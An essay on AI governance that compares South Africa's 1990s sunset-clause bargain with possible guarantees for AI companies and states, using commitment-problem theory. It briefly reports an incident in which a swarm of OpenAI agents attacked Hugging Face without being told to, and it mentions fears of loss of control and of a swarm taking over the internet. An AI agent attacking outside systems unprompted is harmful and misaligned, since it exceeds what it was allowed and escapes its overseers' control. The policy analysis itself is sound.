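# Could transition guarantees win AI companies' and leading states' consent to international control?

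## What is a transition guarantee, and why consider one for AI?

A transition guarantee is a promise to those who hold power under an old order that they will keep part of their position for a time if they accept a new one. It can include reserved posts, protected jobs or a temporary veto. It normally has a sunset clause, which ends it on a fixed date or when a stated condition is met. Some researchers want the companies and states that lead in artificial intelligence (AI) to accept international control of it, and a transition guarantee is one thing those companies and states could receive in return. South Africa's move from apartheid to majority rule in the 1990s shows how such a bargain works.

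### Slovo's proposal

In late 1992 the National Party, which had run apartheid, and the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, were preparing to resume talks on a new constitution. Neither had beaten the other. Joe Slovo, chairman of the South African Communist Party and a former chief of staff of the ANC's military wing, argued in *Negotiations* (1992), an article in the journal *African Communist*, that the ANC would therefore have to offer its opponents something. Two of his suggestions, both quoted in Dixon's *Winning democracy in South Africa* (1992), caused an uproar. The first was a sunset clause in the new constitution that would make power-sharing compulsory for a fixed number of years. The second was to respect existing contracts or pay retirement compensation when restructuring the civil service, police and army.

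Slovo explained his reasoning to the journalist John Carlin in *ANC radical softens his line* (1992). "My motivation is purely selfish," he said. He argued that even with 60 or 70 per cent of the vote, the ANC would win political office but not control of the state. The same officials, judges, soldiers and police would still be in their jobs the day after the election, and some of them could wreck a new government from within. He thought most of them were not political but worried about their jobs and pensions, so a clear promise on both would separate them from the hard right. He suggested three to five years of power-sharing, and an amnesty. We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* records that the ANC also had no civil service of its own ready to take over.

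The offer did not include permanent power-sharing, because Slovo rejected any compromise that would permanently block the way to non-racial democracy. He also ruled out equal power-sharing. Minority parties would sit in the cabinet in proportion to their seats but could not paralyse it.

Pallo Jordan, a member of the ANC's National Working Committee, thought this seriously misjudged how old regimes behave. He wrote that an ANC that kept the old security forces in place would be "building its own funeral pyre", because armies that democrats had coddled had only been emboldened by it. Slovo conceded part of this in the interview that Dixon reprinted. He agreed that co-opting opponents would not contain them by itself and that they might well use their seats for sabotage, but he relied on an organised public and an electoral mandate to hold them in check. He argued that waiting was also risky,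 because nobody could promise that the ANC would be stronger in two years, and the economy it hoped to inherit was deteriorating. In November 1992 the Working Committee adopted a negotiating document based broadly on Slovo's paper.

### What the interim constitution promised

Much of the proposal became law in the interim constitution, the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993* (1993), which took effect on 27 April 1994. One change worked against the National Party. Slovo had imagined several years of power-sharing after the final constitution was in place, but the interim constitution limited power-sharing to five years from the first election, before the final text was written.

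Any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name an Executive Deputy President. If fewer than two parties reached 80, the two largest could each name one, so the second-largest party was guaranteed a post. Any party with at least 20 seats could also claim places in the cabinet. The quota for each place was the combined seats of the participating parties divided by one more than the number of ministerial portfolios. Each party received one portfolio for every full quota it held, and any left over went to the parties with the largest remainders. If parties holding all 400 seats took part and there were 27 portfolios, the quota would be 400 ÷ 28, or 14.28 seats. A party with 80 seats (5.6 quotas) would be entitled to five ministers and have a good chance of a sixth.

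The President had to consult the deputies and seek consensus on which portfolios each party received, but made the decision if they could not agree, so none of this amounted to a veto. Each party's leader had the final say only over which of its members filled its portfolios.

Civil servants kept their jobs, subject to later legislation, and the state could not reduce their pensionable salaries below the existing level. To guard against a last round of favours, the drafters let a commission headed by a judge reverse contracts, promotions and benefits from April 1993 to September 1994 that it found improper.

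A large enough ANC majority might have voted power-sharing away when it wrote the final constitution, so the drafters of the interim constitution protected it. The new parliament had two years to write a final text, which had to comply with a list of Constitutional Principles that parliament could not amend. Principle XXXII kept the power-sharing executive substantially in place until 30 April 1999. The final constitution could not take effect until the Constitutional Court had certified that it complied with the principles.

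### How the bargain ended

The National Party took six places in the cabinet in 1994, according to the Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame database. One went to its leader, the former State President F. W. de Klerk, who became second Deputy President. On 8 May 1996 parliament adopted the final constitution, the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996*, which kept the power-sharing rules only until 30 April 1999. De Klerk promptly took the party out of government. The Independent reported in *National Party steps out of SA coalition* that the main reason was the lack of power-sharing after 1999.

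In remarks carried by the Deseret News, de Klerk also complained that the party's influence inside the government had been declining for some time and that the ANC was behaving as if it no longer needed partners. The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa Sets 'Unity' Behind As National Party Splits Away* similarly reports that the ANC had learned how to govern, that de Klerk had become increasingly a figurehead, and that the party was losing support among Afrikaners because of the partnership.

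The ANC kept its promise, but the guarantee did not save the National Party, which chose to give up almost three years of guaranteed seats and dissolved in 2005. Southern (2020) argues in *The pitfalls of power sharing in a new democracy* that sharing power itself hurt the party at the polls and contributed to its end. One case is not enough to separate that effect from the damage done by the party's record of running apartheid.

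### The four parts of the bargain

In general terms, the bargain had four parts. An incumbent could block the change or undermine it afterwards. The incumbent feared the successor that the change would bring to power. The successor offered the incumbent a protected position, and that protection had an end date.

Each part depends on the others. The ANC had reason to offer protection only because the National Party and its officials still had power, and they valued that protection only because they feared majority rule. The end date helped on the ANC's side by letting Slovo tell angry supporters that they were postponing full majority rule, not surrendering it.

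### Who leads in AI, and what control would cost them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. In December 2026, the companies at the frontier include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Fortune (2026) also counts Meta among the leading labs. The leading states are the United States and China. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from ISS African Futures, puts China about seven months behind. Below, "incumbents" means companies or states, such as these, that now lead in AI and would lose freedom or advantage under international control.

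The work is heading toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as AI that outperforms humans at most such work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

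Some incumbents say they want a way to slow down. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for one. The incumbents' losses would depend on the kind of control they accepted.

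A pause is an agreed halt to the development of more capable AI. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted a treaty for one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under a simple pause, a company could keep selling its existing models but could not build the next one, which investors have paid for. A leading state would stop adding to its lead. Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the July appeal was easier to sign because it separated pacing from a pause.

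Binding limits let AI development continue below some ceiling, for example on computing power or on particular capabilities. The incumbent gives up the freedom to set its own speed. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the means as a slower research timeline, compulsory transparency for the labs, and a wider spread of power across companies and countries. Spreading power more widely would also take away part of the incumbent's lead.

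A joint project is a single AI development programme that several governments own or oversee. The research group Forethought notes in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that such proposals generally require all frontier development to happen inside the project. A company would therefore lose its central business or continue it as a contractor, and the leading state would have to share decisions it now makes alone.

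### The bargain carried over to AI

A leading state can block any of these arrangements by refusing to sign. It has an obvious motive to refuse if it cannot check that its rival is keeping the agreement, and the means of checking, known as verification, are weak. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* questions whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that countries may worry about giving up a lead only to be overtaken, but answers that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could enforce a halt without every country's agreement. If that is right, fewer states can block an arrangement than it first appears, which makes the consent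 of those few more important.

Companies do not sign treaties, so their position is closer to the South African civil service's than to the National Party's. Most of the people who know how to train and test frontier models work for the companies that a new authority would have to supervise, so the authority might hold office, in Slovo's sense, without having real control.

The feared successor is harder to identify for AI, because no international AI authority exists yet. A company might fear a regulator that shuts down its main business, or a joint project that absorbs its staff and models. A state might fear an institution in which other states can outvote it. Both also fear a competitor that stays outside the agreement or cheats on it. The South African talks had no close parallel to this danger.

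An incumbent that refuses a guarantee may not keep the freedom it has today. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* predicts that if a private company builds the first AGI, its government will step in anyway and hastily set up a government-led project without other countries. A company that believed this would compare a guarantee with a takeover on worse terms. De Klerk's party faced a similar choice in 1992, when it could no longer govern in the old way.

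Four offers could supply the protected position:

- A guaranteed role gives the incumbent a seat in the new body, or a reserved share of its work. The cabinet posts and the deputy presidency are the South African equivalent.
- An expiring veto lets it block certain decisions for a set period. Slovo refused to give the National Party anything so strong.
- Compensation pays it for what it loses, as Slovo's retirement money would have paid departing officials.
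- Equity gives it shares in a joint project, and so a part of any later profits. Nothing in the South African settlement resembles this.

The end date could be fixed, like 30 April 1999, or it could depend on an event, such as the completion of a permanent treaty or the arrival of AI with a specified ability.

### The idea so far

No one appears to have explicitly proposed the South African bargain as a way to win over AI companies or leading states. The technology investor Prosus (2026) comes near it, citing the transition as evidence that South Africans can build good institutions for AI, but does not suggest a deal with incumbents.

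Parts of the idea already exist, mainly in proposals for interim AI treaties, which states would sign quickly and bind themselves to replace with definitive ones. Forethought favours "explicitly interim governance arrangements" for a multilateral AGI project. It also suggests restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, partly because that could help win industry's support. Forethought describes most of the series containing these proposals as work in progress that it does not plan to continue. It would give credible assurances about sovereignty to the countries left outside the project, whereas South Africa's interim constitution gave assurances to the party that was handing over power.

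## On what terms have AI companies and leading governments said they would slow down?

### Who can refuse

A government can pass a law that forces its own AI companies to slow down, but nobody can impose such a law on the United States or China. A guarantee offered to a leading state would therefore have to secure its permission, while one offered to a company would secure only its cooperation.

A company's cooperation is still worth having, because the new authority would need its engineers and because a company can spend money to defeat a bill it dislikes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June 2026 that the company would put "substantial financial backing" behind its own legislative proposals. Anthropic could also use that money to oppose other people's proposals.

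Outside pressure can make refusal damaging for a state too. The MIRI team's coalition of chip-controlling countries would apply this kind of pressure. But the government still decides for itself whether to agree, and it can withdraw later if the deal no longer serves its interests. A company cannot opt out of a national law, at the start or later, unless it moves abroad.

Company consent and government consent also depend on each other. Neither an American company nor Congress can make a Chinese competitor slow down. When an American company says it will slow down if everyone else does, it is in effect asking the US government to get China to agree to a slowdown.

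### What the companies have offered

Anthropic called for more and more control of AI during 2026. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules modelled on the US system for certifying aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of any model it judged too dangerous.

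Amodei would limit that power to the four named risks and require the law to guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Of Anthropic's requests, this one most resembles the promises to South Africa's civil servants, because it protects the company from the new authority, whereas most of the others concern competitors.

The June rules would govern which models a company could release, but would not directly limit how fast it could build them. Amodei conceded that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft and might then need harsher rules, but he thought it was too early to write those.

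On 28 July, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal for tools to slow AI development. They wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown itself (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies that build frontier models, including smaller ones such as Thinking Machines. Amodei was among them. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. By early August there were 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

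A staff petition does not bind an employer, but this one had some support from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Axios, he told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

On 12 September Amodei went further and called for an immediate slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, so each advance speeds up the next. He wrote that this had begun across the industry around the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

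His version of pacing would let training continue. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as the research nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check the company's safety practices and report incidents. They examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
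- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, without waiting for anyone else. It made no such promise about its speed.

Other companies' leaders quickly endorsed the essay. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right"; Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to Trent's blog post *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), which otherwise presents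 the essay as a way for Anthropic to protect its position.

A company gives up very little by endorsing a slowdown that nobody has yet organised. Decisions that lose it money or time are better evidence that it is willing to slow down, and OpenAI made two of these. In August it said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. In late September Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

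Despite the delay, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). On the day of Altman's announcement, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In a leaked prospectus for a share sale, Anthropic likewise laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

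In November, Amodei (2026) listed five elements for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The first three would mostly let outsiders see what a company is doing. The last two would restrict how fast it could go, and a leading company would lose the most from them.

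In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Yet on 7 December Betz reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two positions are compatible if Amodei doubts that anyone can meet the condition soon. In that case his support commits Anthropic to little today, although a government could hold the company to it if China ever agreed.

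### What Washington and Beijing have answered

In September Altman told Fortune that President Trump and President Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Neither showed any interest. Ten days before they were due to meet, Trump wrote that the only guardrails the country needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On the same day Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. Fortune reported both remarks in an article that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

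Trump received Xi on a state visit later that month. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes two results: a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, and encouragement of further cooperation. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and officials could use it under a later agreement, but it does not oblige either country to build AI more slowly.

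Trump's main domestic offer to the companies was an agreement that did not require them to slow down. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu, it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

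Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the voluntary accord into binding regulation. Companies would then have to submit to audits, but nothing in the accord's published outline would make them slow down. Washington has therefore been readier to accept inspection than limits on speed.

Beijing objected partly because of who Amodei was and what else he asked for. In the September essay, he proposed coordination with China but also asked the US government to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking machines from it, and to act against smuggling and remote use of foreign data centres. Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that China's commerce ministry condemned the essay. The Fortune article adds that many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to keep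 the lead.

That reading has some basis in the essay. Amodei promised that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If both countries slowed by the same amount, China would stay about as far behind as it is now. That would reassure American companies but give Beijing little reason to sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

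Amodei's reasoning helps explain why second place would be so hard to accept. In the June essay, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A Chinese official who believed this would worry about China staying behind by any margin, just as Amodei worries about China getting ahead.

Guo left room for talks, since he defended global governance of AI while attacking the American debate about it. But neither government has publicly said what it would want in return for slowing down, so the case for offering either one a particular guarantee depends on inferring its terms from its fears.

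### What the companies are asking for

The companies have been much more specific. Their conditions fall under three headings: reciprocity by rivals, verification and legal cover.

The most common condition is that rivals slow down too. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites one market-leading company's statement that it would expect to slow or briefly halt its work if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. Axios describes the labs' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but each gains by going faster whatever the others do, so without an enforceable agreement they all race. The signatories of the July statement acknowledged that no single lab could realistically slow down alone.

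Anthropic wants more reciprocity for larger concessions. It unconditionally agreed to admit outside evaluators and urged its rivals to do the same. For pacing, it wants other frontier companies in democracies to join, and for a pause, it wants China to join as well. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that pacing does not require China's participation because the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Washington could therefore get substantial pacing from American companies by binding all of them at once, before any treaty with China.

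OpenAI, however, decided to slow Astra without a promise from anyone. A company will apparently accept some delay alone when it sees a specific danger in its own model, perhaps because it would suffer much of the damage from an early release. In an open-ended slowdown, by contrast, the company would give up its place to rivals for a safety benefit that everyone would share. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic has gone back and forth on the value of slowing down unilaterally.

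Verification makes the reciprocity believable. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for checking any promise to pace development, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who can see how a company trains its models could notice it secretly breaking a limit. But evaluators can work only where the company, or its government, lets them in. They could not inspect a Chinese laboratory unless Beijing agreed, and the September essay itself treats checking compliance as one of the serious challenges of global coordination.

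The request for legal cover arises because US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back production. A private agreement to delay new models could look like a cartel. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Lawfare article argues that antitrust risk, real and imagined, already discourages the labs from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause.

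Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The objection that companies would use an exemption to protect their dominance is serious, but how much they need one depends on how the slowdown comes about. If Congress ordered every frontier company to slow down, they would need an exemption much less, because they would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other. An exemption therefore matters most for a voluntary deal reached before legislation. A government would also give up little by granting one, and could set it to expire once a law took over.

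Anthropic has not asked for every legal protection it might want. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay, Amodei says that a federal AI law should generally leave states free to set stricter rules, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. A company seeking as much as possible in return for its consent would probably have asked for protection from both stricter state rules and such lawsuits.

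None of these statements includes a request for payment. In his June essay, Amodei even suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" could help fund income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. The rewards he proposes are for countries. Democracies would form a coalition that shared chips, the economic benefits of AI and mutual defence, and would make membership "as attractive as possible" so that others wanted to join. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries outside the coalition would be under pressure to join because they would lose access to chips and the machines for making them.

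Some of what Anthropic wants would still benefit it financially. It supports three bills in Congress on chips: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Willison reports that it also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. These measures would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not anyone slowed down. They also make a deal with China harder, because China would be asked to cooperate while being kept behind. A negotiator could offer concessions on them. Relaxing chip controls in stages as China allowed inspections would give Beijing a reason to agree, although Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls".

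The companies have asked mainly for assurance about rivals. This request recurs in staff petitions and executives' essays over several months, which is consistent enough to take seriously. But public statements may not reveal whether a company also wants money. A company that warned of catastrophe and then asked to be paid to help prevent it would badly damage its reputation, so it would have good reason to ask only in private. Investors, who have the most to lose, have also said very little. Those in a company valued at $1.4 trillion have paid for years of future growth, and we can't infer what they would accept from a chief executive's support for pacing.

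If the stated conditions are sincere, money alone would not win the companies over. If a government paid a company the full expected profit on a model it agreed not to build, while a competitor built an equivalent one, the company would still lose its customers and probably many of its researchers. If the competitor were Chinese, the company's country would also lose its lead. Compensation could be more effective once every rival was bound, because the remaining opposition would then come from shareholders who still wanted growth.

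Office looks more promising if it gives the holder access to inspection reports. A seat on the body that receives them would let a company or state see for itself whether the others were complying, which would provide some of the assurance it has been asking for. A seat that conferred only status would do nothing about a rival's secret data centre. An equivalent offer to China would have to address its rank as well as the risk of cheating. Salib's prediction concerns a deal that leaves China second permanently, so it remains unclear whether Beijing would accept second place for a few years if the agreement set an end date in advance.

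## When can a party giving up power believe what it is promised?

A treaty might promise Beijing that second place would last only five years, or promise an American company a seat on the body that receives inspection reports. The recipient has little reason to accept either promise unless it expects the other side to keep it once the recipient can no longer enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. They developed the theory mainly to explain wars, but it applies to any bargain in which one party gives up power first and is rewarded later.

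### Why a good bargain can fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is wasteful, so two states that fight over territory would both have been better off agreeing beforehand on some way to divide it. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. One is that each side hides its real strength and resolve to get better terms. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when the two sides know everything about each other.

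Fearon's main example is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can. The rising state would gladly promise to be moderate later to prevent an attack now. But once it is stronger it can demand more, and the declining state will have to give way. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. This can happen even if neither state is greedy or dishonest.

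Before the First World War, German and Austrian leaders watched Russia's military power grow. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, where an assertive Russian policy could endanger the Austro-Hungarian empire. Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He claims that this problem made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

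*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one of them builds it. An AI incumbent could also respond less violently, by refusing to sign, continuing to build, and using its lead while it still has one. Below, "holding out" covers both responses.

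### The condition for a deal

Suppose two parties compete for a prize that pays 1 a year forever. One of them is strong now but expects to weaken. This declining party can either accept a deal or hold out, which means forcing a contest whose winner keeps the whole prize from then on.

Both parties value a payment due next year at a fraction δ of the same payment today, a payment due in two years at δ², and so on. If δ = 0.9, a payment of 1 every year forever, starting now, is worth 10 today (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on).

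Let D be what the declining party can secure by holding out now, which is its chance of winning times the value of the stream, minus its losses from the conflict. Let D′ be the same quantity a year later, when its chance of winning is lower.

The best deal the rising party can offer has two pieces. This year it can hand over the entire prize, which is worth 1. Next year it will be stronger and will set the terms, so it will give the declining party just enough to stop it from holding out then, which is D′. It can promise more, but the declining party knows that it will have no reason to pay. Because D′ comes a year late, it is worth δD′ today. The declining party therefore accepts only if

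1 + δD′ ≥ D

Fearon writes the same condition in terms of the rising side's chances of winning a war. The declining side attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are those chances this year and next, and c is the damage a war would do to the declining side.

An example shows how tight the condition is. Suppose conflict would reduce the declining party's payoff by 1, and its chance of winning now is 60 per cent. Then D = 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If its chance will fall to 55 per cent next year, D′ is 4.5 and the best deal is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, slightly more than D, so the party accepts. If its chance will fall to 50 per cent, D′ is 4 and the best deal is worth 4.6, so the party rejects it.

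*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) puts the limit on believable promises higher. Fearon assumes that the rising party will dictate terms next year and keep everything the two sides gain by avoiding a conflict. Powell allows that the declining party might get those gains instead. The rising party can then credibly promise any amount that still leaves it as well off as fighting would. If each side would lose 1 in a conflict, avoiding it gains them 2 in total, and the most the rising party can promise for next year goes up from D′ to D′ + 2.

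| Declining party's odds next year | D′ | Best deal if the rising party keeps the savings (Fearon) | Best deal if the declining party gets them (Powell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4.5 | 5.05 | 6.85 |
| 50% | 4 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 30% | 2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

The declining party needs 5. On Fearon's assumption, a deal survives only if its odds stay above about 54 per cent, while on Powell's they can drop to about 34 per cent. The threshold therefore depends heavily on who will set the terms later. A treaty that gave the declining party a real say over future revisions would bring the threshold closer to Powell's.

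The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. In Powell's general version, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding conflict. He finds the same pattern in models of coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. In the example, a fall from 60 to 30 per cent in a single year rules out a deal on either assumption. If the same fall took six years, at five percentage points a year, a deal would be possible every year even on Fearon's assumption.

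### Adding a guarantee

Now suppose the rising party also offers a guarantee worth G from next year, and the declining party thinks it will honour the guarantee with probability q. If it does, the declining party gets G instead of D′. If it does not, the declining party falls back on D′. The condition becomes

1 + δ[qG + (1 − q)D′] ≥ D

In the hard case, the odds fall to 30 per cent and D′ is 2. If G is 6, the left-hand side is 1 + 0.9 × (2 + 4q), which reaches 5 when q is about 0.61. The declining party therefore has to think the promise somewhat more likely to hold than to fail, but it does not have to be certain.

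A larger promise lowers the confidence that the declining party needs, but it also raises the rising party's temptation to cheat. A guarantee of 6 is 4 more than the rising party would have to concede once it was strong, so that party would gain 4, or two-fifths of the whole prize, by breaking its word. A guarantee of 4.5 would leave it only 2.5 to gain, but the declining party would then have to be about 98 per cent sure of getting what it was promised.

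Nobody can measure a real company's or government's position this precisely, but the inequality is useful for sorting proposals by how they work. An offer can give the recipient more at the start, improve its fallback position (D′), or make the guarantee larger or more reliable. Outside pressure works on the other side of the inequality. A coalition that cut off an incumbent's chip supply would lower D, and the incumbent would then accept less.

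### Losing power and losing money

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000) argues that rulers sometimes block technologies that would make their countries richer because economic change can also take away their political power. The winners may promise to compensate them, but after the change the winners no longer need to keep that promise. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that the fear of losing money explains the blocking, because a group strong enough to keep out a new technology should also be strong enough to let it in and tax the proceeds. Groups that had only money at stake and little political power, such as the English weavers known as Luddites, failed to stop the machines.

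In their model, a monopolist controls the government and can pay to keep out a rival with better technology. If it admits the rival, it gives up its existing profits and risks losing office, along with the revenue from taxing citizens. It can tax the rival's sales, but only if it stays in power. It blocks the rival if its existing profits plus the citizen tax revenue it would put at risk, minus the revenue it can expect from taxing the rival, exceed the cost of blocking. A monopolist that is sure of keeping power will therefore welcome a sufficiently better technology, even though it loses its old business.

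Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to the spread of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, while the Russian Empire had 501 and the Habsburg Empire 1,357. Landowners in all four stood to lose from industrialisation. In Britain the House of Lords protected their political position, and in Germany they allied themselves with the industrialists and later obtained tariffs on farm goods. Neither group tried to stop the factories. The Russian and Habsburg elites resisted industrialisation because they expected it to bring political upheaval. Russia's rulers changed course only after they lost the Crimean War and saw how vulnerable their backwardness had made them.

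The explanation is plausible, but Acemoglu and Robinson call their account of the differences speculative, and these countries differed in many other ways. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), they add that elites are also unlikely to block change when they face a lot of political competition. Elites are most likely to block it when competition is limited and their power is under threat.

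If this is right, an incumbent offered ten annual payments will want to know who will control them in year five. If it is promised only money, it will depend on the goodwill of whoever holds power then, so it has reason to ask to keep some power itself.

### What makes a guarantee believable

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, found that players reached better joint outcomes when the rules gave them more ways to commit themselves, even when committing required them to redistribute power.

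The recipient of a promise can keep some power of its own. This raises D′, because the recipient still has a fallback, and it raises q, because the promiser has something to lose by cheating. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to limit its own new strength to avoid being attacked. In classical European diplomacy, other powers expected a state that had gained territory to let its rivals make compensating gains. In AI, a company that kept its research staff and some of its computers while a joint project started up could resume work if the project broke its promises. It could also resume work even if the project had kept them, so the other parties would want limits on what the company kept.

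A gradual handover helps for the same reason. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell, building on Fearon's later work, shows that a series of small concessions need not end in war if no single one shifts the balance of power sharply. In his version, if fighting would destroy a fraction d of the prize, fighting is certain only if one concession shifts the odds by at least d/(1 − d). If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, that threshold is 25 percentage points.

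An incumbent could hand over computing power and staff in stages, but the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained system) are harder to divide. Once another party has a full copy, the company permanently loses exclusive control of that model.

#### Outside enforcement

The best evidence concerns outside enforcement. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Only 20 per cent of civil wars in those years ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. Walter argues this is because two states can make peace and keep their armies, whereas the sides in a civil war have to disband or merge theirs, which leaves each defenceless just when the other could gain most by cheating. Failure to agree on terms was a smaller obstacle, since the sides held serious talks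 in 17 of the 41 wars and drafted at least a ceasefire in 16 of those.

In six wars an outside power promised to protect the sides while they carried out a settlement, and all six were settled. Only two of the other 35 were. That comparison overstates the effect of the guarantees, because in 24 of the 35 nobody negotiated seriously, so there was no deal to guarantee. But even among the 11 wars with serious talks and no guarantee, only those two were settled. Both cases, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the theory fairly well, since the rival parties there had no organised armies of their own to give up.

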